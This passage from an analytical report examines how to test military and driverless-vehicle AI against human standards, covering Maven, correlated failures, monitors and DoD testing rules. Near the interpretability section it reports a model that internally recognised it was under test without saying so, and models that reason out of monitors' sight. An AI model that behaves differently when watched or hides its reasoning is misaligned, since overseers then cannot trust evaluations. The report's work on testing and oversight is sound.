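The examiner can trust the person mainly because nearly all applicants were sensible to begin with. If engineers adjust their machines until they pass this test, almost all the machines will pass, sensible or not, and the share of passing machines that are sensible will fall from 44 per cent back towards 30.

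Koopman concludes that a driving test is a useful minimum, but that a driverless car also needs evidence of sound engineering. Regulators don't certify airliners on test flights alone either.

One reply is that people fail unpredictably too. In 1994 two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings notes that one investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, list things that make soldiers worse at identifying targets, including noise, heat, lack of sleep and doing two tasks at once. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one. In one experiment, people who were holding a gun were more likely to think somebody else was holding one. So an examiner who tests a rested scout on a quiet range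 can't be sure how she will do after three nights without sleep.

Some of the human traits that a driving test relies on can do harm in war. The wish to stay alive, which makes drivers careful, can make a frightened soldier shoot too early. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine with no life to protect can wait until it has identified what it is facing, even at the risk of being destroyed.

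This reply narrows the gap between people and machines but doesn't close it. Armies have long experience of how exhaustion affects sentries, so they rotate them, but they have much less experience of what makes a particular network fail.

A better argument for the human standard is that testers can measure it and the public can understand it. A minister or a soldier can understand "as good as a trained scout". Without such a baseline, an army might reject a machine for making mistakes and keep using people who make more.

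But the army has to have measured the baseline, and often it hasn't. Trabucco and Heller cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles that were lost, or 77 per cent. That figure is a share of losses, not an error rate, and it is so high partly because the Iraqis destroyed only eight. To set a pass mark, the army also needs to know how many times crews had to tell friend from enemy. If each of the 27 losses came from one mistake, the error rate was 0.27 per cent if crews made 10,000 such decisions, and 2.7 per cent if they made 1,000. The same problem affects Trabucco and Heller's figure that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

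### Which human?

Road regulators have had to be more exact about which human a machine should match. The simplest choice is the average driver. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison in a two-part test for driverless cars. Henry Liu, who led the work, wants the US government to introduce such a test. He told Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already have basic third-party tests, while the United States lets companies certify their own vehicles.

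The first part of the test is modelled on a human driving test and covers 14 kinds of situation, such as another car cutting in. Liu and colleagues grade each cut-in by comparing how hard the driverless car must brake to avoid a crash with how hard people braked in 11,701 real cut-ins. In a high-risk case, the car has to brake harder than people did in about 99 per cent of those cut-ins. Testers run each case three times, and the car fails if it collides even once. In the second part, the car drives through simulated traffic so that testers can estimate its crash rate.

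Autoware.Universe, a free driving program, passed six of the test's 14 situations according to the paper's abstract, or eight according to the main text. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human driver's rate of about three per million miles.

This program is easy to reject, but one close to the human rate is much harder to judge. A car that crashes exactly as often as people do has a 5 per cent chance of covering a million miles without a crash (e⁻³ = 0.05). So it takes about a million crash-free miles to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car is better than the average driver.

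Grading difficulty by human standards has its own weakness, because machines also fail where people don't. Autoware.Universe stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90 per cent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The licence test could miss such failures because it leaves out cut-ins that people would find trivial. Simulated traffic can reveal them because it also includes easy situations.

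The average driver is also a rather low standard, since the crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one by requiring ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

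UN Regulation 157, which many countries apply to automated lane keeping on motorways, expresses a similar idea in numbers. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation includes a model of a "competent and careful" driver to determine what is preventable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver reaches full braking, at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, 0.6 seconds later.

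Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour when another car, travelling at 40, moves in front of it. The gap shrinks by 5.6 metres a second until the model driver brakes. It shrinks by 6.4 metres in that time, and by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match, so the model driver avoids a crash if the gap is at least 10 metres to begin with. A machine that started braking after 0.2 seconds would need only 4.7 metres. Its main advantage, a faster reaction, could prevent crashes at gaps of between 5 and 10 metres, but it could pass the test without preventing them because a careful human would have crashed.

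Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its software with an imaginary driver who is better than any real one, never impaired and always watching the danger. In 2022 its researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the person who had to react, first with this driver and then with Waymo's software. The imaginary driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 per cent. The sample was small, and the company was testing its own product.

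"A trained scout" is as ambiguous a standard as "a human driver". Suppose scouts find 85 per cent of vehicles when they are fresh, but only 60 per cent on average over a wet winter. A drone that finds 70 per cent all year round would do worse than fresh scouts but better than the winter average. The winter average is the more relevant standard for an army deciding what to send out in February.

### Maven against the analysts

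The best-known military comparison is between Project Maven and human analysts. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps did so 84 per cent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises these figures from Bloomberg's February 2024 reporting. They apply to the networks of that time, not today's.

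Maven had failed by the human standard, but US forces were already using it. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said Maven's algorithms had located rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea, according to an excerpt from the Bloomberg feature published by the news site OODA Loop (2024).

This may have been reasonable, since people reviewed what Maven found and could never have looked at everything themselves. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. Suppose a team of analysts has time for a tenth of the images. Without Maven, it would find 84 per cent of the objects in that tenth, or 8.4 per cent of the total. Maven could search all the images and find 60 per cent of the objects. This calculation ignores false alarms, which are not in the published figures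 and could take up much of the analysts' time.

Newer claims are more favourable but less precise. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which oversees part of the programme, lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives that Maven has helped with. The wording leaves unclear whether the models have reached the human level or are only closer to it. Kraus quotes a senior member of the Maven team who, recalling a friendly-fire incident in 2011, said that "the machine can't be worse than a human," but in the 2024 figures it was worse. Vision models have improved a good deal since then, so Maven may have caught up with its analysts on some images, but nobody appears to have published a newer comparison.

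Even an up-to-date comparison would not settle where to use the machine. Manson told Bateman that US planners expect to accept more mistakes at sea in a Pacific war than in a city. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, most of those that remain will be hostile. An algorithm that can detect a ship but not identify it might then be good enough. The same error rate would be much harder to accept on a street full of civilians, even if human analysts did no better there.

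### Equal averages, unequal risk

A human performance standard usually compares one machine with one person, but armies use many of each. Suppose 100 units watch the same scenes and each misjudges 2 per cent of them. On average, two units are wrong per scene. In this example, the army can cope with two errors at once, but not with ten or more.

If the units err independently, the chance of this is

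P(10 or more errors) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to 100

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of 100. The answer is about 3 in 100,000. If the units are identical and receive the same picture, they are all right or all wrong together, so all 100 fail in 2 per cent of scenes. That is about 600 times as likely, although each unit is exactly as accurate as before.

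Real units fall somewhere in between. In the table below, some scenes fool every unit, and the remaining errors are independent.

| Share of a unit's errors that all units make together | Average number of units in error | Chance that ten or more err at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 0.003% |
| One tenth | 2 | 0.2% |
| Half | 2 | 1% |
| All | 2 | 2% |

If only a tenth of the errors are shared, the risk is already about 60 times as high as with independent errors.

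A hundred scouts would not be fully independent either. People tend to misjudge the same pictures, and good camouflage may fool most of them. Identical drones would see a tank from different distances and angles, so some might recognise it when others didn't. The difference between scouts and drones is therefore probably smaller than the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. This difference also matters less if the drones are spread over a hundred unrelated places, because they seldom face the same difficulty on an ordinary day. But snow can still affect all of them overnight, and a faulty software update can do so within minutes.

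An enemy makes the problem worse, because the 2 per cent is an average over the scenes testers chose, and an enemy who finds one that fools the drones will try to recreate it wherever they fly. Sparrow and colleagues call such shared failures "coherent" and warn that they could occur across a whole force.

Identical machines have advantages too. An army has to examine every scout separately, but a test of one drone's software is evidence about every copy, so the army can make that test far more thorough. Once engineers have fixed a fault, they can install the fix in every drone.

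Using two designs makes losing every drone at once less likely, but losing half of them more likely. Suppose 50 drones use one network and 50 use another, and each network is wrong in 2 per cent of scenes, independently of the other. The chance of losing all 100 at once falls from 2 per cent with a single network to 0.04 per cent (0.02 × 0.02), but the chance of losing at least half nearly doubles, to 3.96 per cent. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the army can manage with 50.

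If the harm from errors simply adds up, as when each false report wastes a minute of an analyst's time, only the average matters. But if many failures at once would be much worse than the same number spread over a year, the army needs another limit besides the human standard, such as a maximum chance that ten drones fail together.

### Do the laws of war set a human standard?

The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets. Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon satisfies this rule if it distinguishes as well as soldiers do.

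Trabucco and Heller think that machines should be compared with soldiers, and that hardly anyone has done this properly. They propose breaking the rule into tasks and measuring how well people and machines do each. For instance, to spare a civilian truck full of building supplies, an attacker has to recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck, that it is civilian, and that it isn't carrying ammunition.

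Another of their examples is a real incident from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass in an area where US forces had been attacked. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and took the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one of the group and injured four. Trabucco and Heller suggest that machines might eventually do better in such cases, as they do not get tired or frightened and would not mistake a truck for an enemy one just because they expected to meet the enemy. The last claim is doubtful, because a network may well learn to expect military trucks if most of the trucks in its training pictures were military. Trabucco and Heller accept that machines still have poorer judgement than people, and their case is based more on the weaknesses of soldiers than on demonstrated strengths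 of machines.

Others hold that whether a machine can match soldiers is irrelevant. In 2021 Austria, Brazil and five other states argued that the law requires "context-specific, value-based judgment by human beings", which a machine cannot replace. On this view, even a machine that never made a mistake would fall short, because it also matters legally who makes the judgement.

The main treaty, the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants "at all times", and it prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. It does not mention the performance of an average soldier, so such a weapon would be unlawful even if soldiers were no more accurate. But the treaty does not demand perfection. Attackers have to do "everything feasible" to check that a target is military. When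 an international tribunal judged attacks during the siege of Sarajevo, it asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected.

So the law sets a human standard, but it applies to the person who orders the attack. The US Department of Defense states in its *Law of War Manual* that the rules bind people, not weapons. A commander has to judge whether the weapon can be expected to tell a tank from a school bus in the terrain and weather where it will be used. A test in which the weapon did as well as soldiers is useful evidence if the conditions were similar, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

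The comparison with soldiers matters more directly when a commander can choose between soldiers and autonomous weapons. The treaty requires attackers to choose means that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, where feasible. Trabucco and Heller infer that a state with autonomous weapons will have to use them whenever they are more likely than soldiers to comply with the law, and soldiers otherwise. Restricting the weapons to targets that are unquestionably military can make them safer, but also makes them less useful.

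Cummings considers cruise missiles more accurate than pilots against buildings and bridges whose positions are already mapped. But Cummings would require more than human performance for moving targets, allowing an autonomous weapon to attack them only if it had been shown to be "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". Cummings argues that armed forces would then have a duty to use it. In 2019 Cummings thought that no system based on machine learning was close to meeting this standard.

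Requiring machines to outperform humans by a margin is a reasonable way to allow for what a test leaves out, but it is less effective against shared failure. Suppose engineers halve the error rate of the 100 identical units, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Each unit now errs half as often as a soldier who errs in 2 per cent of scenes, but all 100 units still fail together in one scene out of a hundred. For 100 such soldiers who err independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same scene is only 3 in 100,000.

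## What must testing do when the system does not think like a person?

An army's scouting drone will spend most of its service in situations that nobody has tested, whatever pass mark the army sets. There are too many situations to test them all, and nobody knows how to draw a fair sample. Sparrow and colleagues therefore concluded in 2018 that counting successful missions can't establish whether an autonomous system is dependable. Testers also have to examine how the system reaches its results and deliberately search for situations in which it fails.

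### What a clean record proves

Suppose the drone completes n test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the flights are independent and representative of real use, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5 per cent. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is given by

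(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A hundred flights without a failure therefore show only that the drone fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of flights. Showing that it fails less than once in a million flights takes about three million flights without a failure. If each flight lasts an hour, ten drones flying day and night would need 34 years. A single failure raises the number of flights needed to about 4.7 million.

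Results from a test flight are often less independent than they look. A drone that films one tank for ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, produces 300 nearly identical pictures. A network that gets one right will probably get the others right too, so together they count for little more than one trial.

The test flights also have to resemble real use. Suppose the army flies 300 missions in summer without a failure, which puts the failure rate below 1 per cent. In winter a fifth of its missions are over snow, where the drone fails half the time. The failure rate is then at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent, ten times the bound, which was correct only for summer conditions.

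Nobody puts a human scout through 300 trials, let alone three million, because her examiner already knows a great deal about people. Statistics can express this. The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian methods, which combine test results with what testers knew beforehand. In a simple version, testers treat their earlier knowledge as if it were worth m clean trials. (Formally, they start by giving p a beta distribution with parameters 1 and m.) The bound then becomes

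p ≈ 3 / (n + m)

To show that a scout fails at fewer than one task in a thousand, testers need n + m to reach 3,000, where n is the number of trials they run and m is the number of trials their prior knowledge is worth. If an examiner's experience of people is worth, say, 2,990 trials, a human scout needs only ten more. For a network of a new design, m may be close to zero, so testers must run nearly all 3,000. They can justify a larger m only by learning how the network works.

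### Finding the stage that failed

Suppose the organisers of an exercise park a tank under netting in a farmyard, and the drone flies over the valley without reporting it. Engineers can't tell from the missing report what to repair. Sparrow and colleagues want testers to check that the sensor worked, then trace the failure to perception, reasoning or the choice of action. The drone may also have missed the tank because it had learned to follow roads and never pointed its sensor at the farmyard.

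| Source of the failure | What the drone's records would contain | Likely repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The camera followed the road and never covered the farmyard | Train the drone with vehicles far from roads |
| Sensor | A thermal image blurred by condensation | Heat or replace the lens |
| Perception | A sharp image with the label "tractor" | Add training pictures of tanks under netting |
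| Reasoning | The right label, but a world model that treats the tank as one the drone has already reported | Correct the rule for matching vehicles |
| Selection | A new tank in the world model, but no message | Change the reward function or the policy |

Testers can check a suspected cause by replaying the flight in a simulator and changing "tractor" to "armoured vehicle" by hand. If the drone now sends a report, its later stages work, at least in this case. If it still sends nothing, it has a second fault that the wrong label was hiding.

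Sometimes the blame is harder to assign. Suppose the perception system gave the shape a 30 per cent chance of being an armoured vehicle. A correct report earns 10 points and a false one loses 5, so a report would have scored 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 points on average, and sending nothing was the right choice under the drone's scoring rules. Sparrow and colleagues count a choice as bad only if it conflicts with the mission's goals despite a complete and correct description of the world. Testers should therefore check other shapes to which the drone gave a 30 per cent chance. If 60 per cent of them were armoured vehicles, the estimates are too low and the perception system needs repair. If about 30 per cent were, the estimates are sound, and the commander has to decide whether missing an armoured vehicle matters more than the scoring implies.

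Even when a failure is clearly one of perception, the cause can be a poor algorithm or poor training pictures. These causes are especially hard to separate for rare targets. If the army has only 50 pictures of a new enemy tank, engineers will use each one many times in training, and any they hold back for testing will look much like the rest. The network can then pass the test by learning the peculiarities of those 50 pictures.

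Some failures cannot be fixed. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects vehicles by their speed. A fast vehicle stands out from the ground, so if the radar misses it, engineers should be able to fix the fault. A slow vehicle looks much like a tree moving in the wind. Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real vehicles, so someone has to choose between the two kinds of mistake. A parked vehicle may be indistinguishable from the objects around it, whatever engineers do. Engineers can use physics to predict which problems will be easy for radar. Sparrow and colleagues point out that many autonomous systems have no theory that allows such predictions, so an army may spend years retraining a drone to find something that its camera cannot show.

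Faults in perception, reasoning and action selection all contributed to the crash of Uber's test car in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she was crossing the road. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, because its designers wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. Investigators needed the car's detailed records to find these faults, and they would have missed two of them if they had stopped at the wrong labels.

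### The OODA loop as a test plan

The Department of Defense organizes this kind of testing around the four steps of the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. Testers check observing by measuring the sensors' noise and calibration and finding out what happens when a sensor breaks. They check orienting by varying the drone's initial settings to see how much its success depends on them. Tests of deciding cover conflicting goals and shortages of time or energy, and tests of acting cover physical limits and reliability. Testers can run the orienting and deciding software through many simulated situations without flying the drone.

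Testers can also use the loop to examine the connections between steps. The department warns that a system can fail even when every component works, for instance because testers gave each component only ideal inputs. A tracking program that received perfect detections in the laboratory may count one tank as three if the tank disappears behind trees and reappears twice. Delays also add up. If perception takes half a second, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second moves ten metres before the drone can respond.

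The OODA loop is a useful checklist, but it works only if the machine has steps to check. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a single network to turn pictures from a car's front camera directly into steering commands. They never trained it to find the edges of the road, though some of its units came to respond to them. Testers could compare its steering with a human driver's, but it kept no list of lanes and obstacles to check against the real ones. If a drone built this way missed the tank in the farmyard, testers could not assign the failure to just one of the table's rows for perception, reasoning and selection.

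Testing provides a reason to copy people in one limited respect. A drone that keeps entries such as "vehicle, moving north" may do its job no better than a drone trained end to end, but testers can check the entries against the vehicles' real positions. Sparrow and colleagues caution that the information most useful to a person on a mission is generally not the most useful to a machine on the same mission. Requiring entries that people can read might therefore make the drone easier to test but slightly worse at finding tanks. That could be a good tradeoff for an army that has to approve the drone before a war.

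### Recording what happens inside

Testers need records to diagnose why a system succeeded or failed. The Department of Defense uses the term cognitive instrumentation for built-in tools that record a system's sensor readings, its internal description of the surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. With these records, testers can tell a programming error from a lack of training data or a broken sensor. They can also notice when the system succeeded for the wrong reason, as when a drone finds a tank because of the mud around it, which would still raise its score.

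The quantity of data is a practical problem. If a network produces ten million internal numbers for each picture, at two bytes each, and receives 30 pictures a second, a complete record takes up 600 megabytes a second, or more than two terabytes an hour. A small drone can't carry the equipment for this, so engineers have to choose in advance what to keep, and they may leave out something they later need. The department also accepts that records may not be enough to make an AI component understandable, and in 2025 it said resources for the method were lacking.

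Interpretability research aims to turn those internal numbers into something people can understand. It has made progress, but its goals have become more modest. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards a full account of the mechanisms inside its language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks this way, so people who only read what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. The team also investigates incidents to find out why a model acted as it did, which is the same task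 as finding out why the drone missed the tank.

Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving particular practical problems.

One such tool translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes a set of these numbers in words, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, so a description that omits something important scores lower. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it had recognised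 a test, although it had not mentioned this in its writing. Some current models recognise tests, so their behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

Training does not directly reward the descriptions for being true, or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings by other methods. A tester would have to do the same.

The method is also a poor fit for the scouting drone, because both copies need to handle written language, which an ordinary image network can't do. It may be possible to read image networks more directly. A well-known obstacle was that single units seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack their concepts together almost arbitrarily. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence was misleading. Almost none of the units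 in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were.

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the wider argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it solves only part of the tester's problem. Suppose engineers find a unit in the drone's network that responds to gun turrets. They have good reason to worry about tanks without turrets, and they can test for that. But they can't know whether the unit will respond to a turret half covered in snow until they try it. At present, interpretability helps testers mostly by explaining failures they have already found and suggesting where to look for more.

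### Searching for failures

A thousand computers that each simulate one flight a minute can complete three million flights in 50 hours. The bound of one in a million then applies to simulated flights. To apply it to real flights, testers have to show that the simulator is accurate. Suppose they repeat 300 of the simulated flights with a real drone and get the same result every time. By the 3/n rule, the simulator could still give the wrong result for up to about 1 per cent of flights, so the real failure rate could also be about 1 per cent, however many simulated flights were completed without a failure.

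Simulation is still useful because it can reveal failures cheaply and allows tests that would be too dangerous with a real aircraft. The Department of Defense advises testers to alternate between large numbers of simulated tests and a few realistic ones, and to use government-owned simulators rather than the developer's. It also recommends software that randomly varies light, weather, terrain and sensor noise, which produces combinations nobody would have thought of. But people still choose what to vary and by how much, so random variation won't produce burnt-out tanks unless someone includes them.

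A simulator doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Sparrow and colleagues think a crude model of the weather can be good enough, as long as the simulated sensor data arrive in exactly the form the perception system expects. But testers should be careful about judging realism by eye, because a simulated tank may look convincing to a person and still lack the fine texture the network relies on, or have a texture that gives it away.

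Random flights are also an inefficient way to find failures, because most of them are easy. Boundary search concentrates on the conditions where the system's behaviour changes. Suppose the drone finds a tank with no snow on it and misses one that is completely covered. Testers then simulate a tank that is half covered. If the drone finds it, they try three quarters, and if not, a quarter. After seven steps they have located the change to within 1 per cent of cover, while testing every percentage point would take about a hundred runs. Tools such as the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, search for regions where a small change in the conditions produces a large change in the result. The army can then use its few real flights to test those regions.

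Boundary search works best for a machine that fails as a person does, with more snow always making the task harder. If the drone misses the tank only when snow covers between 20 and 22 per cent of it, perhaps because the pattern then resembles a rock, a search that goes from half cover to three quarters will never find the failure. Sparrow and colleagues note that no general theory predicts the location or size of the regions where a system will behave in ways its designers never imagined. Boundary search also does not measure how often a drone will fail in service. Half of its simulated flights near the boundary may end in failure because testers chose the hardest ones, so they still need a representative sample to estimate the rate.

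In adversarial testing, testers play the enemy and try decoys, jamming and images altered to mislead the network, or use AI to search for attacks automatically. This can uncover weaknesses that ordinary weather and terrain would rarely reveal.

The Department of Defense acknowledges that the result depends on how well the testers imagine the enemy. Human testers may think first of tricks that would deceive a human, and so miss the odd patterns that deceive only a network. Automated search helps find these patterns, but a failed attack is weak evidence of safety because the attack may have been poor. An enemy who captures a drone can also keep experimenting with it long after the army's testers have finished.

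### Monitors that take over

Some failures will get past every test. The Department of Defense therefore also recommends runtime assurance, a separate program that watches the system while it operates and takes over when it is about to break a limit. If the drone heads for the edge of its permitted area, the monitor can turn it round or bring it home. The monitor follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it thoroughly and may even be able to prove mathematically that its code implements them correctly. It works regardless of why the network chose the wrong heading, so it suits machines whose reasoning nobody fully understands.

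A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the drone heads for the edge of its area on fewer than one flight in a thousand, and the monitor fails to stop it on fewer than one such occasion in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the drone leaves its area less than once in a million flights. By the 3/n rule, each claim takes 3,000 trials without a failure, so the total is 6,000 trials instead of the three million needed to test the combined result directly. Confidence in the combined result falls to about 90 per cent, because either claim could be wrong. The department accepts weaker evidence about the rest of a system that has a proven monitor.

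The assumption of independence is the weak point in this calculation. Suppose that on one flight in 10,000 an enemy transmitter gives both the drone and its monitor a false position, so the drone strays across the border. It will then leave its area at least a hundred times as often as calculated.

A monitor also catches only violations of limits that somebody can write down. Such limits are easy to write for height, speed and distance. A monitor can't enforce "do not miss a tank", because it would need better perception than the drone has. The department calls defining safe limits a significant challenge when many quantities interact. In war, there may also be no safe response when the monitor detects a problem. A driverless car can usually stop at the side of the road, but a drone that flies home whenever something goes wrong could lead the enemy to its operators.

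A human monitor avoids some of these problems but can stop paying attention. The safety driver in Uber's car was supposed to take over in an emergency but was looking away from the road. Sparrow and colleagues blame the plan as much as the driver, because people are bad at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

### Arguing from incomplete evidence

Someone must eventually decide whether these partial results are enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated purpose. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence from tests, analysis or simulation. It should also list and answer the reasons a claim might be false, which specialists call defeaters.

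For the drone, the main claim might be that it finds at least 80 per cent of parked armoured vehicles in open country in summer. That claim depends on several smaller ones, including that the simulated pictures were realistic enough and that nobody has retrained the network since the tests. One defeater might be that the army used its own tanks as targets, and enemy tanks have a different shape. Testers have to write such assumptions down in the assurance case, so everybody can see which ones have no evidence.

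A long and orderly assurance case can make poor evidence look convincing. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case (an assurance case about safety) was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People could easily make the same assumption about a drone whose earlier version did well. The Department of Defense adds that it is difficult to calculate how much confidence a whole case deserves when parts of it depend on judgement. An army can reduce the danger by giving the job of finding defeaters to people who gain nothing if the drone enters service.

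### Testing again after every change

The evidence in an assurance case applies to only one version of the system. Retraining can erase old skills, so engineers who retrain a drone on pictures of snow need to test it again on sand. After each change, n in the 3/n rule returns to zero unless testers have good reason to believe that the change makes no difference. An army that flies 300 test missions a month without a failure, but retrains the network every month, never gets its upper bound on the failure rate below 1 per cent.

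The Department of Defense suggests keeping critical software separate from the rest to reduce testing. A change to the screen that displays the drone's reports then needs only a limited test, because it can't affect the flight controls. This works well for ordinary programs but helps much less within a single trained network, because retraining may alter any of its weights and testers can't tell in advance which abilities will be unaffected. They can automatically rerun every old test scene, which catches lost abilities as long as the scenes covered them.

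Systems that learn in service change without any update from engineers. The department imagines a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, including harmless brown ground. A test shows only how such a vehicle behaved that day. If the vehicle spends months in ordinary conditions, it may also lose what it learned in training about rare but important ones. Sparrow and colleagues suggest a compromise: the system can keep learning but can't act on what it has learned until people have checked it.

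A new mission can make old test results irrelevant even if the software stays the same. Human crews often adapt to new missions. According to the department, the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was meant for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous aircraft that navigates by satellite, and passed its tests in a minor conflict, may be unable to adapt when an enemy jams the signals. Testers have to find this out before the army sends the aircraft on such a mission.

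For these reasons, the department wants testing to continue after a system enters service, with automatic records of its performance and teams that keep trying to make it fail. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly ten missions a day would reach three million flights in about eight years. But the record is useful only if someone discovers the failures. An analyst who looks at the picture will usually catch a false report, but a tank that the drone missed may never appear in the records.

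## Do armed forces test with these differences in mind?

American rules for testing military AI account for many of the ways machines fail differently from people. The rules are most detailed for systems that recognise objects and least detailed for language models, which US forces have used to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. The offices that apply the rules are short of staff, and the Pentagon now puts speed first. Britain and NATO have broadly similar principles, while China has published very little about how it tests.

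### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It requires realistic tests of both kinds, including tests against an enemy who adapts. Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, with a few exceptions such as supervised guns that defend a ship against missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in an urgent case, but the waiver does not cover the testing.

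Some of the directive's provisions would make little sense for people. An approved autonomous weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, targets, operating locations or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered, whereas a soldier who has qualified with a rifle doesn't have to requalify to carry it in another country. Reapproval is a sensible response to distribution shift, although the directive sets no measure of what counts as substantial. Before a weapon enters service, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

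The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. The scouting drone is therefore outside it, even if artillery fires at whatever the drone reports. Whether targeting software counts as a weapon system is disputed. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven in support of Ukraine, agreed that Maven was a weapons system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

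These rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and then review it every year. A week after the order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the update shortened testing.

### Pictures the developers have not seen

The scouting drone does come under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI in military systems generally. Operational testing examines how a system performs in realistic use, and live-fire testing how well it survives attack and how much damage it does.

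The manual's most useful requirement is about data. It distinguishes four sets, which for the drone's perception network would be sets of pictures.

| Data set | Who has it | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Developers | Adjust the network's weights |
| Validation | Developers | Choose settings, using pictures from the same source as the training set |
| Test | Developers and testers | Check the finished network |
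| Independent test | Testers only | Estimate how it will perform in service |

The independent test set must share no pictures with the others. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and include out-of-distribution cases. For example, if the developers trained the drone's network on summer pictures, the testers' set should include pictures with snow.

Keeping these pictures secret matters even if the developers are honest. Suppose they have ten versions of a network, each of which recognises 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and they test all ten on the same 400 pictures. Chance typically moves a score up or down by about two points (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02). If these variations are independent, the best of the ten will score about 83 per cent on average. Developers who report that score will overstate the version's accuracy by about three points, because it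 will still average 80 per cent on new pictures.

The testers' own pictures lose their value in the same way if developers learn the score every month and keep any changes that raise it. The manual calls for this independent set to grow over time, which helps. But the pictures may be synthetic, and testers can include only the unusual conditions they have thought of.

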